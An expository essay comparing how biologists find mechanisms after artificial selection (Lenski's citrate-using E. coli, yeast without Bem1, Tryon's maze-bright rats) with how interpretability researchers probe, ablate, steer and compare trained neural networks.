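# Finding the mechanism after selecting the behaviour, in experimental evolution and in trained AI systems

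## Selecting a behaviour first and looking for its mechanism afterwards

Artificial selection means choosing which members of a population reproduce, generation after generation, so that a trait becomes more pronounced. The breeder must be able to measure the trait but does not have to know what produces it. People bred dogs for herding long before anyone knew what a gene was, and laboratory scientists often still select for a trait before they know its mechanism. They breed rats for skill in a maze, or keep bacteria in flasks for thousands of generations, and afterwards look for the genes and molecules behind the change.

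AI developers also select for behaviour first and look for the mechanism afterwards. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose numerical settings a computer adjusts repeatedly until the output is good enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those mechanisms. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that its practitioners should study a sufficiently complex network as biologists study an organism, because the structure that matters emerged in training and nobody designed it.

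A post-hoc mechanism is an account of how a behaviour arises, worked out after selection or training has produced it. The account may be correct, or it may just be a plausible story that fits. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, so judging the account requires knowing how researchers found and tested it.

### The biologist's procedure

An organism's genotype is the set of gene variants in its DNA. A trait is any measurable feature of the organism, such as its weight or the number of wrong turns it takes in a maze. A mutation is a change in the DNA, often a copying error, that the organism can pass on. Selection requires differences between individuals. Some are standing variation, which the population already contains when the experiment starts, and others come from new mutations that arise during it. A colony of wild-caught flies has plenty of standing variation, but a population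 of bacteria grown from a single cell has almost none, so selection in it depends mostly on new mutations.

Cooper (2018), in *Experimental Evolution as a High-Throughput Screen for Genetic Adaptations*, defines experimental evolution as founding populations from ancestors of known genotype and propagating them under controlled conditions. The longest-running example with microbes began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, describes how, every day, his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, through about 6.7 generations, until the sugar runs out. Nobody chooses which bacteria to move, but those that leave more descendants make up more of the next day's 1 per cent.

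The twelve populations are replicates, meaning independent runs of the same selection from the same or an equivalent start. The laboratory also freezes samples at intervals, and the cells survive, so the ancestor, the organism as it was before selection, can compete against its descendants decades later. People who select on rats or flies seldom have a frozen ancestor they can revive. Instead, they compare the selected line, the population bred for the trait, with control lines, which live in the same conditions but breed without regard to the trait.

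Researchers then compare genomes, or gene activity, which is how much each gene is in use in a given tissue. They usually find too many differences. McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, remarks that the difficulty used to be finding mutations and is now deciding which of them caused the adaptation. Replicates help narrow the list, since a gene that mutates repeatedly in separate populations has probably come under selection. Lenski and his colleagues sequenced 264 bacteria from his experiment and found that, in populations with ordinary mutation rates, more than half of the protein-altering mutations were in 2 per cent of the genes. But long genes collect more mutations by chance, so McDonald recommends comparing the count with a null model that accounts for gene length. In animals that reproduce sexually, the list also includes harmless variants that were inherited along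 with the favoured one because they are near it on the genome, which is called hitchhiking.

The mutations left after this sorting are candidates, or suspected causes that nobody has yet tested. According to McDonald, researchers can test a candidate either by engineering the mutation into the ancestor or by restoring the ancestral sequence in the evolved strain. Both methods are laborious, and a laboratory can rarely test more than a few dozen mutations this way in one experiment. Even a clear result may not reveal the mechanism. Lenski reports that experiments with such strains have proved a number of mutations beneficial, but that "how they are beneficial is often unclear", partly because the genes involved influence so many processes in the cell.

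It also matters what the experimenter actually selected, which may differ from what they intended. McDonald recounts an experiment in which a machine picked out the most brightly fluorescent yeast cells every 24 hours. The machine measured brightness per particle, and the yeast evolved to occasionally form clusters, which are brighter than single cells, rather than to change how strongly it expressed the fluorescent protein, as one would expect.

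### Yeast without an essential protein

Some biologists go further and claim that these experiments can uncover workings of the cell that ordinary methods would miss. The most fully developed example in Yi's *Experimental evolution and proximate mechanisms in biology* (2017) is how budding yeast determines where on its surface a new bud will grow. The protein Cdc42 has to gather at one spot. Another protein, Bem1, holds the parts of the machinery together, and deleting it nearly abolishes the cell's ability to establish that spot, according to *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network* (2026).

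Laan, Koschwanez and Murray (2015), in *Evolutionary adaptation after crippling cell polarization follows reproducible trajectories*, deleted Bem1 and let the sick yeast evolve for a thousand generations. Growth improved within the first twenty generations. They sequenced the populations at successive stages and found that the early gain came from mutations that destroyed Bem3, a protein that normally switches Cdc42 off. Losing Nrp1, a protein with no obvious connection to budding, also helped. Losing Bem2 helped only in cells that had already lost Nrp1, an example of epistasis, in which one mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present.

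Yeast geneticists already knew that deleting Bem1 or Bem3 alone is harmful. Yi argues that nobody had reason to expect that deleting both would restore normal budding, and that there are too many pairs of genes for researchers to test them all, whereas the combinations arose without researchers' help among tens of millions of competing cells. He concludes that a feedback loop around Cdc42 is essential and that the individual regulators are dispensable.

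The experiment shows that yeast can bud properly without Bem1. It is less clear whether ordinary yeast relies on the same arrangement. *Global genetic rewiring* still identifies the module that depends on Bem1 as the main driver in unmutated cells, so an evolved strain may have its own solution. In *Evolutionary cell biology comes of age*, Dey, Fritz-Laylin and colleagues (2025) add that laboratory evolution can act only on traits someone can measure, and warn against "just-so" arguments that treat every observed change as an adaptation.

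### Forecasting a response without a mechanism

Breeders can predict how far a trait will move in one generation with no knowledge of genes at all. They use the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the trait's average among the chosen parents minus its average in the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on to their offspring. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

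Suppose a colony of rats averages 60 errors in a maze, and the breeder mates only good performers, which average 40. The selection differential S is then 40 − 60 = −20. With a heritability of 0.3, the response R is 0.3 × (−20) = −6, so the next generation should average 54 errors. The remaining 14 errors of the parents' advantage came from chance on the day of the test, from upbringing, or from combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up.

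The forecast can be accurate even if the breeder does not know why the offspring do better. A heritability of 0.3 could reflect one gene of large effect or several hundred of small effect. The selected rats might have had better memories, a keener sense of smell, or less fear of an unfamiliar box, and the calculation would be the same.

### The developer's procedure

The rule that trains a neural network has no term for mechanism either. A network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Its parameters, which mathematicians write together as θ, are the adjustable numbers that fix how strongly one unit affects another; a large network has billions. Its activations are the temporary values that the units take on while the network processes one particular input. The loss, L, is a single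 number for how wrong the output is. Training by gradient descent repeats one step over and over:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here ∇L, the gradient, gives for each parameter how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a parameter stands at 2.0, its gradient is 3 and η is 0.01, the new value is 2.0 − 0.03 = 1.97. Every parameter moves at once, each in the direction that reduces the error most quickly. (Gradient descent alters one network little by little and does not choose among many, so its likeness to selection is itself open to question.)

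In reinforcement learning, the network produces a complete answer or plays a game to the end, and a person or a program scores the result. The update then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score doesn't depend on which internal process produced the result, much as the yeast sorter selected bright cells regardless of how they became bright.

Developers usually train a language model, a network that produces text, to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. In the comparison with experimental evolution, the model before fine-tuning corresponds to the ancestor, a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) to a frozen sample, and training runs from different random starting values to replicates.

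Researchers start interpreting the model once it behaves as they want. Sharkey and colleagues describe this work as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. Single neurons tend to make poor parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions (patterns of activity across many neurons) and circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a task together). They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

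Probing is one of four recurring techniques. A researcher trains a simple classifier to read some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the network's activations. A flexible classifier can find patterns even in noise, so a careful researcher also trains one on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the original. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard probing only as a good source of hypotheses, because a network may carry information it never uses.

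In ablation, the removal test, the researcher replaces a component's activations with zeros, average values or values from a different input, and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. If the network gets 90 per cent of answers right when intact and 18 per cent after the ablation, it has lost 1 − 18/90 = 0.8 of its performance. That figure means little until the researcher has also ablated random components of the same size, as Barez and colleagues recommend. The losses from those ablations give the base rate, which is how often a component picked at random would pass the same test.

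Steering starts with a behaviour and looks for a corresponding direction in the model's activations. To study refusal, for example, researchers average the activations over requests the model refuses and over matched requests it answers, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations makes the model refuse more, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

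Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after a stage of training, as a biologist compares an evolved genome with its ancestor's. Like genome comparison, it produces false leads, because current methods cannot tell whether a feature that seems new after fine-tuning is actually new or a slightly rotated version of one the model already had. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra argues that one can fully understand a network's internals only by considering how they developed.

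### The ladder of evidence

Biologists and interpretability researchers rely on the same few kinds of evidence, which form a rough ladder.

| Evidence | In an organism | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A variant, or a gene's activity, differs between selected and control lines | A probe or model diffing links a component to the behaviour |
| Removal | Disabling the gene, or restoring the ancestral version, abolishes the behaviour | Ablating the component abolishes the behaviour |
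| Installation | Putting the variant into the ancestor creates the behaviour | Adding the component or direction to the earlier model creates the behaviour |
| Prediction | The account forecasts untested crosses, mutants or conditions | The account forecasts outputs, failures or edits nobody has tried |

A correlation between two things doesn't show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a layer whose activations accurately predict refusal. An earlier layer may encode something else that causes both the activations and the refusal. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether a model that gave in to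 a particular harmful request would have refused if one activation had been different. Evidence at one level does not settle claims at the next. Removal and installation are both interventions, so even together they do not settle counterfactual claims.

If removing a component disrupts a behaviour, the behaviour needs that component under the conditions of the test. But the component may support everything the system does, as fuel does in a car, so researchers check whether removing it also disrupts unrelated behaviours. If the behaviour survives the removal, the component may still matter in normal running, because networks and cells often have backups. Necessity also depends on the rest of the system. Yeast badly needs Bem1, for example, but much less so if Bem3 is absent.

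Installation comes closer to what people usually mean by a cause, but a component that is enough to produce a behaviour may not be the one that produces it in the selected line. Steering, for example, can push a model into a behaviour along pathways the model does not normally use. Epistasis causes the opposite problem, because a mutation that did matter may do nothing in an ancestor that lacks the other mutations it depends on. In interpretability, a "sufficiency" test often keeps a circuit intact inside the trained model and replaces the activity of everything else, so it never involves the ancestor. Barez and colleagues write that, by such tests, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour and is rarely compact, necessary and sufficient all at once.

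Prediction is the most demanding test of an account, because the account has to cover cases that weren't used to develop it. Kästner and Crook describe a good example from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and his colleagues had proposed that a circuit of about 50,000 parameters detects curves by building them up from short line segments. One of the team then built a replacement circuit, setting its weights by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. Kästner and Crook count this as a severe test because a false hypothesis would very probably have failed it.

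Two different mechanisms could agree on every case tested so far and differ on the next. An explanation that holds at one checkpoint may also be wrong about a later one. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carry out an algorithm change during training while the algorithm itself persists.

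## Bacteria that evolved to eat citrate

After fifteen years and about 31,500 generations, one of Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The species almost never does this, and microbiologists use the inability to help tell *E. coli* from its relatives. The researchers took about another decade to work out the mechanism, and they had to correct their own account along the way.

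Citrate had been in the flasks since the first day as a chelating agent, an additive that binds metal ions. The medium contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, the sugar the bacteria normally live on (1,700 micromoles per litre against 139). For 31,500 generations, the daily transfers in Lenski's laboratory selected for cells that did best on a small amount of glucose, not for citrate use.

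### Replays from frozen samples

In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) weighed two explanations for the long wait. The trait might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any of the populations at any time. Or the decisive mutation might have depended on earlier ones that had built up in this population, a dependence biologists call historical contingency.

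Blount used the frozen samples to test the two explanations. He thawed cells from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again. If the trait required only a single rare mutation, old and recent cells should have been equally likely to evolve it, but if it depended on earlier mutations, cells frozen after those mutations should have been more likely to do so.

No citrate users appeared among 8.4 × 10¹² ancestral cells, or among another 9 × 10¹² cells from 60 clones (strains each grown from a single cell) that dated from the first 15,000 generations. In 2012 Blount, Barrick and colleagues reported in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* that 13 of the 270 clones in the replays had produced citrate users, for a total of 17 mutants. All 13 clones came from generation 20,000 or later.

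Finding none in so large a sample puts a ceiling on how often the ancestor can produce such a mutant. If the rate is μ per cell, the chance of seeing no mutants among n cells is about e^(−μn), which falls to 5 per cent when μn reaches 3. A higher rate would very probably have produced at least one, so

μ < 3 ÷ (8.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹³

or fewer than four mutants in ten trillion cells. Blount and colleagues report the same ceiling. The later clones exceeded it, though the mutation was still very rare in them.

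Blount, Borland and Lenski published the replays in 2008, before anyone had identified the mutations involved. They could say that something in the population's history had made the trait more likely to evolve, an effect they called potentiation. The necessary mutation may have become more frequent, or it may have had an effect that it would not have had in the ancestor.

### A silent gene under a new promoter

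By 2012 the group had sequenced the genomes of 29 clones from the population, nine of them citrate users. *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate in air, partly because it uses *citT*, a gene for a transporter that brings citrate into the cell, only when oxygen is absent. All nine citrate users carried at least two copies, end to end, of a 2,933-letter stretch of DNA that included *citT*. The researchers then checked more clones from generations 33,000 to 40,000 and found the duplication in all 33 citrate users and none of the 27 non-users.

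An extra copy of a silent gene would normally be silent too, so the position of the copy matters. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, and the promoter of *citT* is inactive in air. The duplicated segment ends just inside *rnk*, a neighbouring gene whose promoter is active in air. The two copies sit end to end, so the *rnk* promoter at the end of the first copy lies just ahead of *citT* in the second, and the cell makes the transporter in air.

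To check this, the group swapped *citT* for a set of genes that make bacteria glow. The cells gave no light above background in air under the original *citT* promoter, but they glowed under the *rnk* promoter. The new junction between the two segments gave much less light, with small peaks in two clones from generation 32,000.

The researchers tested the new junction by inserting one copy ahead of *citT* in a clone from generation 32,000 that could not use citrate. The clone gained the ability, but only weakly. Its cells took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, whereas the experiment moves cells to a fresh flask every 24 hours. Even so, they outcompeted their parent strain by 1.0 per cent. The researchers also tried several times to put the junction into the ancestor's chromosome and failed, possibly because their method relied on spotting growth on citrate,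 which was barely detectable even in the later clone. The 2012 test therefore used a strain that already carried other mutations from 32,000 generations of evolution.

For the removal test, the researchers collected 13 descendants of a citrate user, each of which had lost the ability to use citrate, instead of deleting the duplication as is usual. All 13 had also lost the duplication. Tandem copies drop out of a genome fairly easily, so one or two such losses might have been coincidence. It is hard to explain all 13 that way, especially as every working citrate user the group examined still had its copies.

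The group also examined 19 citrate users that had evolved afresh from thawed cells in the replays, and all of them had mutations affecting *citT*. Eight had duplications much like the original, but no two had the same end points. In six others, a mobile piece of DNA that carries its own promoter had inserted next to the gene. One had a long stretch of chromosome reversed. Most of these mutations clearly put *citT* under a new promoter, so the same mechanism had arisen independently through several kinds of mutation.

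### The second transporter

The duplication could explain how the trait began but not why it became so successful. The first citrate users barely grew on citrate, but by about generation 33,000 their descendants had become the majority and the population had increased to several times its former size.

Blount and colleagues attributed the improvement in citrate use to extra copies of the new junction. Some later citrate users had several copies, while early ones had one. To test this, they put the junction on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a cell can carry in many copies, and moved it into the same clone from generation 32,000. This time the cells switched quickly from glucose to citrate and grew about as well as a clone from generation 33,000.

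They also considered a mutation near *dctA*, the gene for another transporter, and judged that it was probably not responsible. Only one of the two clones they had sequenced from generation 33,000 carried the mutation, and the other grew better on citrate.

Early citrate users carried more than 70 mutations besides the one that activated *citT*. To find which of these mattered, Quandt, Deatherage and colleagues (2014), in *Recursive genomewide recombination and sequencing reveals a key refinement step*, used genetic backcrosses, which replace parts of an evolved genome with ancestral DNA, and kept the offspring that could still use citrate well. They repeated this, sequencing the survivors to see which evolved mutations were left. The *dctA* mutation was crucial, and strains with only the *citT* and *dctA* mutations could use citrate fully.

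CitT, the protein that *citT* encodes, brings in a molecule of citrate while sending out a smaller molecule, usually succinate. Citrate has six carbon atoms and succinate has four, so the cell gains only two carbons from each exchange and loses succinate that it needs for the next one. A second transporter, DctA, pumps succinate back in from the medium, so the cell keeps all six carbons and can go on importing citrate.

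The plasmid experiment had shown that many copies were enough to produce strong growth, but not that the few copies in the evolved genomes produced it. Comparing two clones was also a poor test of *dctA*, because they differed in other ways and a different mutation might have made one grow better. Quandt and colleagues allow for this when they write of "*dctA* or equivalent mutations".

Their result also weakened an earlier argument that the trait depended on the population's history. In 2012 the group had put the *citT* plasmid into the ancestor and into clones from three branches of the population's family tree. All four strains could grow on citrate, but only the clone from the branch that had produced the original citrate users grew well, while the other three grew slowly and erratically. The group took this as evidence of epistasis between *citT* and earlier mutations. The backcrosses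 showed that the complete trait does not need those earlier mutations once *dctA* is active. Quandt and colleagues suggested that history might instead have mattered by allowing the first weak citrate users to survive until a *dctA* mutation arose.

### What the earlier mutations did

The replays still gave good evidence that earlier mutations had helped. Citrate users evolved from 8 of the 37 clones from the successful branch, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 from the other two main branches. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two mutations had contributed, one before the branches separated and another in the successful branch. They had a candidate, a mutation in *arcB*, a gene that helps regulate metabolism, but they could not move it between strains to test it.

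Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified a better-supported candidate, the gene *gltA*. It encodes citrate synthase, an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell as part of the cycle that breaks down food for energy. NADH, a molecule that carries energy from that cycle, normally slows the enzyme. The first *gltA* mutation arose before the population could use citrate from the medium, and it stopped NADH from slowing the enzyme.

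The mutation originally helped the population grow on acetate, a waste product that *E. coli* releases and can later take up again. Quandt's metabolic model indicated that the best growth on acetate requires more citrate synthase activity than growth on glucose does, and that the best growth on citrate requires none, since the cell no longer has to make its own citrate. According to the researchers, the mutation also made *citT* activation more favourable. Once the bacteria could use citrate well, the mutation became a burden, and further mutations in the same gene reduced the enzyme's activity. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, still connect the trait with the population's earlier adaptation to acetate.

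The preparatory mutation raised the activity of the enzyme that *gltA* encodes, but without the frozen samples, biologists could easily have concluded the opposite. Comparing only the ancestor with a late citrate user, they would have found mutations in *gltA* and an enzyme that had become less active. The obvious guess would be that lower activity had prepared the way for citrate use.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, then carried out the experiment that the group had been unable to do in 2012. They activated *citT* in the original ancestor and in strains from across the population's first 31,500 generations, and measured whether the change helped or harmed each strain in competition. It slightly helped the ancestor but harmed 11 of 23 intermediate strains.

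The ancestor could already benefit from activating *citT*, but the population then went through a long period in which many of its members could not. This fits poorly with the idea that the population had steadily accumulated the mutations it needed. Leon and colleagues attribute the early delay to competition. At the start of the experiment, many mutations improved growth on glucose, and bacteria with those mutations outcompeted any that gained slightly from citrate.

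Suppose that one mutant completes 1 per cent more doublings than the ordinary cells and another completes 10 per cent more. After 100 generations of the ordinary cells, the first mutant has completed one extra doubling and the second has completed ten. Relative to the ordinary cells, the first has therefore doubled in number, while the second has increased about a thousandfold. The slower-growing mutant is likely to disappear long before it can acquire a second mutation that would make it strongly competitive.

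By generation 31,500 the large improvements on glucose had become scarcer, and later mutations had made *citT* activation useful again in the successful branch. On this account, potentiation matters less for making the trait possible than for giving a weak version of it time to improve. The account fits the replays less well, because in some of them Blount put cells on plates with citrate as the food. Competition for glucose should have mattered little there, yet the ancestor still produced no citrate users. One guess is that its mutants may have grown too faintly to notice, as the failed installation in 2012 suggests.

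### Would stronger selection have been quicker?

Other researchers doubted that history had much to do with the delay. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, deliberately selected for citrate use. Citrate was the only food in some flasks. In others, they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, then left the bacteria with the citrate for the rest of a week before moving them to a fresh flask. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations.

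Most of these came from K-12, a different laboratory strain of *E. coli* from the one Lenski uses. But in nine weeks, 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's ancestral strain also produced citrate users. These grew only weakly, and Van Hofwegen and colleagues did not continue the cultures to see whether they would improve. They sequenced the genomes of four mutants, all from K-12. All four had extra copies of *citT* and *dctA*, and three also had a new promoter for *citT*.

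A difference in the gene *dcuS* helps explain the results. This gene normally switches on *dctA* when succinate is available, but the ancestral strain in Lenski's experiment is missing five base pairs of it. K-12 has a working *dcuS*, so it can recover succinate without a *dctA* mutation. Lenski's bacteria needed one mutation to bring citrate in and another to work around the faulty *dcuS*.

In *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, a commentary on these experiments, Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) proposed that Lenski's daily transfers had kept removing the first steps towards the trait. In their account, the process begins with a duplication of the whole region around *citT*. The gene may be slightly active in dense cultures, which run low on oxygen, and more copies would bring in a little more citrate. As cells with the duplication multiply, there are more copies of *citT*, so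 a rare event that gives one of them a better promoter becomes more likely.

Such duplications are unstable, and Roth and Maisnier-Patin give a loss rate of about 1 per cent per cell per generation. If the duplication brought no benefit during growth on glucose, then at 6.7 generations a day, 6 to 7 per cent of the cells carrying it would lose it each day. After 30 days, only about 13 per cent of the lineage would still have it. Extra DNA can also slow growth on glucose, which would speed the decline. Since each day's transfer to fresh glucose interrupts the selection for citrate use, the duplication might never last long enough to lead to anything better.

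This explanation of the delay is plausible, but nobody has found those early duplications in Lenski's samples. Roth and Maisnier-Patin suggest that the cells may have lost them before sequencing, so their absence is weak evidence either way. The replays are a harder problem for the theory. If the transfer schedule fully explained the delay, clones from generation 5,000 should have been as likely as clones from generation 30,000 to evolve the trait under the same conditions.

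Blount and Lenski replied in an essay, quoted at length in the biology blog Sandwalk's post *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016). They accepted the new experiments and said much of the work confirmed their own. They had already found that suitable clones could evolve the trait within weeks on plates of citrate. They argued that faster evolution under other conditions "in no way undermines the slowness and rarity" of the trait's evolution in the long-term experiment.

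Blount and Lenski objected more strongly to the claim by Van Hofwegen and colleagues that the bacteria had evolved no new genetic information. Both transporter genes already existed, and the mutations changed only when and how much the cell used them. Blount and Lenski replied that a new book also uses existing letters and words, and that evolution generally makes new functions by rearranging what is already there.

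Part of the disagreement comes from the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* distinguishes an event that is simply unlikely from one that depends on an earlier event and may be quite likely after it. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that citrate use is not especially unlikely under the right selection. This is compatible with the Lenski group's claim that, under the group's own conditions, the trait depended on earlier events in the population.

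The argument has continued. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (the LTEE is Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, and Cit+ means able to use citrate in air), treat the delay as a matter of waiting for two independent mutations. They put the chance of activating *citT* at about 1 in 10⁵ and the chance of the *dctA* mutation at about 1 in 10⁹:

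10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁴

They estimate that the experiment had produced about 10¹⁴ cells by the time the trait appeared, so the wait was roughly what chance would predict. But multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that both mutations arise in one cell without help from selection in between. In Lenski's population, the *citT* mutation came first, and descendants of the cell that carried it were still present 1,500 generations later, by which time the *dctA* mutation had appeared in one branch. The second mutation could have arisen in any cell of that surviving lineage. The calculation also doesn't explain why only later clones produced citrate users in the replays.

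Minnich and Hovde also predicted that all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had started with K-12. Their K-12 cultures spent a week in each flask, so the results do not show what would happen with Lenski's daily transfers. Repeating his schedule with K-12, and with a version of his ancestral strain that had a repaired *dcuS*, would test the prediction directly.

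### What changed and what the trait needs

The dispute is about the delay before the trait evolved. Both sides agree that the bacteria need a citrate transporter that works in air and a way to recover succinate. But the mutations that produced the trait are far fewer than the genes it depends on.

K-12 needs the gene *dctA* to grow on citrate, but the gene doesn't have to mutate. When Van Hofwegen and colleagues started with K-12 cells that lacked *dctA*, only one culture evolved citrate use, after 134 days, and it appeared to have activated another succinate transporter instead. Cells that lacked *citT* never evolved the trait in these experiments. Comparing K-12 before and after selection might therefore miss a nearly indispensable gene because it already worked.

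A preliminary screen identified 111 genes that appear to be necessary for growth on citrate. Most of them could have stayed the same during the experiment, because the ancestor already had genes for breaking citrate down, obtaining energy from it, and building proteins and membranes from its carbon. An early citrate user also had more than 70 other mutations, most of which could be reversed without spoiling its ability to grow on citrate. A researcher who studied only the mutations would learn how the ancestor's metabolism gained access to citrate, but little about how it then used the citrate.

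The rest of the cell also affects how well the trait works. In a study published in 2020, Blount and others evolved citrate users for 2,500 generations, some with citrate as their only food. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes many parallel mutations, including extra copies of the region around another metabolic gene, *maeA*, in several lineages. Yet some populations seemed to become less fit, and many cells died. The two transporters had given the bacteria access to a large new food supply, but the rest of their physiology was still poorly suited to it.

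## Rats bred for maze running

Nobody chose which bacteria reproduced in Lenski's flasks, but the psychologist Robert Tryon, at the University of California, Berkeley, chose which rats to breed by how many wrong turns they took in one maze. He called the two lines he bred "bright" and "dull". Over the following decades, psychologists found that the difference between the lines was narrower and odder than the difference in intelligence these names suggest.

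### A maze that kept its own score

Tryon's colleague Edward Tolman began the project. According to McClearn (1962), in *The Inheritance of Behavior*, Tolman thought that if geneticists worked out how many genes affected maze learning and how rats inherited them, psychologists would also learn which abilities made up maze learning. He tested 82 rats, mated the nine best males with the nine best females, and did the same with the worst. The two groups' offspring differed as he had hoped, but the gap shrank in the next generation. He suspected inbreeding, because he had mated brothers with sisters, and he also found that his maze was not a very reliable measure.

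An unreliable measure slows selection, because the heritability in the breeder's equation cannot exceed the reliability of the score. Tolman, Tryon and their colleague Jeffress therefore built a maze that recorded the rats' errors automatically, and Tryon started again with a new, more varied stock.

The new maze had 17 blind alleys. Each rat ran it once a day for food, and its score was the number of blind alleys it entered over 19 runs. Tryon reports in *Individual Differences* that the error scores of an earlier, unselected group had a reliability of 0.99, where 1 would mean that the differences between rats were perfectly consistent.

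He began the selection with 142 rats, breeding the best with the best and the worst with the worst. By the seventh generation the lines hardly overlapped, and the worst bright rats did about as well as the best dull ones. Selection continued until about the twenty-first generation, but it neither moved the lines further apart nor reduced the variation within each line.

Tryon explained the results by assuming that many genes each had a small effect. Suppose there are ten such genes, each with a helpful and an unhelpful version, and the two versions are equally common. A rat has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting two helpful copies of any one gene, so its chance of having them for all ten is

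(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

Such a rat would almost never turn up among 142, but selection can bring the helpful versions together over several generations. When Tryon crossed the two lines, the offspring scored in between, as this account predicts. The account does not explain what any of the genes did in the rat.

### Students who expected bright rats

In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and K. Fode published an experiment that has led some readers to doubt Tryon's result. Rosenthal describes giving 12 psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain. He told six students that their rats came from stock bred for brightness in a maze, and the other six that theirs would probably do badly for genetic reasons. The labels were random, according to UC Riverside's *Bob Rosenthal* (2018), yet the "bright" rats ran the maze faster and more efficiently. Rosenthal attributed this to how the students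 handled the rats.

If students' expectations could make ordinary rats look bright, Tryon's expectations might have done the same. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a commentary that defends the breeding work, replies that nobody handled Tryon's rats during a run or counted their errors by eye. It adds that the students' rats differed far less than Tryon's lines. It also notes that Rosenthal and Fode used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make a weak result look stronger. Even with these tests, most of their results barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

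The reply about automation is right about scoring, since a machine that counts entries into blind alleys cannot favour a rat because of its label. But people still fed and housed the animals, so the lines could have been treated differently outside the maze. Stronger evidence against a pure expectation effect is that the lines still differed long after Tryon stopped selecting, and the "dull" rats sometimes did better. Rosenthal and Fode showed that a label can produce a difference between groups that don't differ genetically, but they did not test whether Tryon's lines differed genetically.

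### Which cues the rats used

To find out why some rats made more errors than others, Tryon removed possible cues after the rats had learned the maze. He switched off the lights, and the rats kept nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 between lit and dark runs in two groups. He then took out four consecutive sections, creating a shortcut, so that a rat following a fixed chain of movements would lose its place. Among 76 rats, the correlation between errors before and after the change was 0.94. In the harshest test, he turned off the lights, covered the maze with a blanket, swapped sections and kept the shortcut. The correlation fell to 0.78 over three runs but was 0.95 on the last of them.

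A high correlation in these removal tests means that the better rats stayed better, and it would be just as high if darkness had added ten errors to every rat's score. The tests therefore help explain why rats differed, which is the right question for selection, but provide little evidence of how any rat found its way. Tryon concluded, largely by elimination, that bright rats were better at forming an abstract sense of direction and distance. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a review of a later navigation experiment whose rats had first trained in Tryon's maze, considers it more likely that rats in the maze learned a sequence of turns. A rat that had learned such a sequence might have resumed it after the missing sections, so Tryon's shortcut does not settle which explanation is right.

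Krechevsky (1933), in *Hereditary Nature of "Hypotheses"*, gave rats from both lines a problem with no solution. They had to choose between a lit and a dark alley, but neither brightness nor position predicted which was open. Many rats settled on a rule anyway. Maze-bright rats tended to favour one side, maze-dull rats tended to follow the light or the dark, and unselected rats showed no overall preference. Krechevsky found no general difference in ability and concluded that maze-brightness was a specific response ability.

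A preference for spatial cues would help in a maze where the correct path never changes. But the groups were small (a summary from the time gives 13 bright rats, and Tryon later gave 23), and Tryon objected that the rats came only from the two extremes of ability. He argued that if the preference explained maze scores, it should also correlate with them among rats of middling ability.

### Food, water and shock

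L. V. Searle gave both lines a wider battery of tests in 1949. By McClearn's account, the bright rats learned better when they were hungry and working for food, as in Tryon's maze, but the dull rats learned better when they had to escape from water. If the lines differed in general learning ability, the same line should have learned better in both cases.

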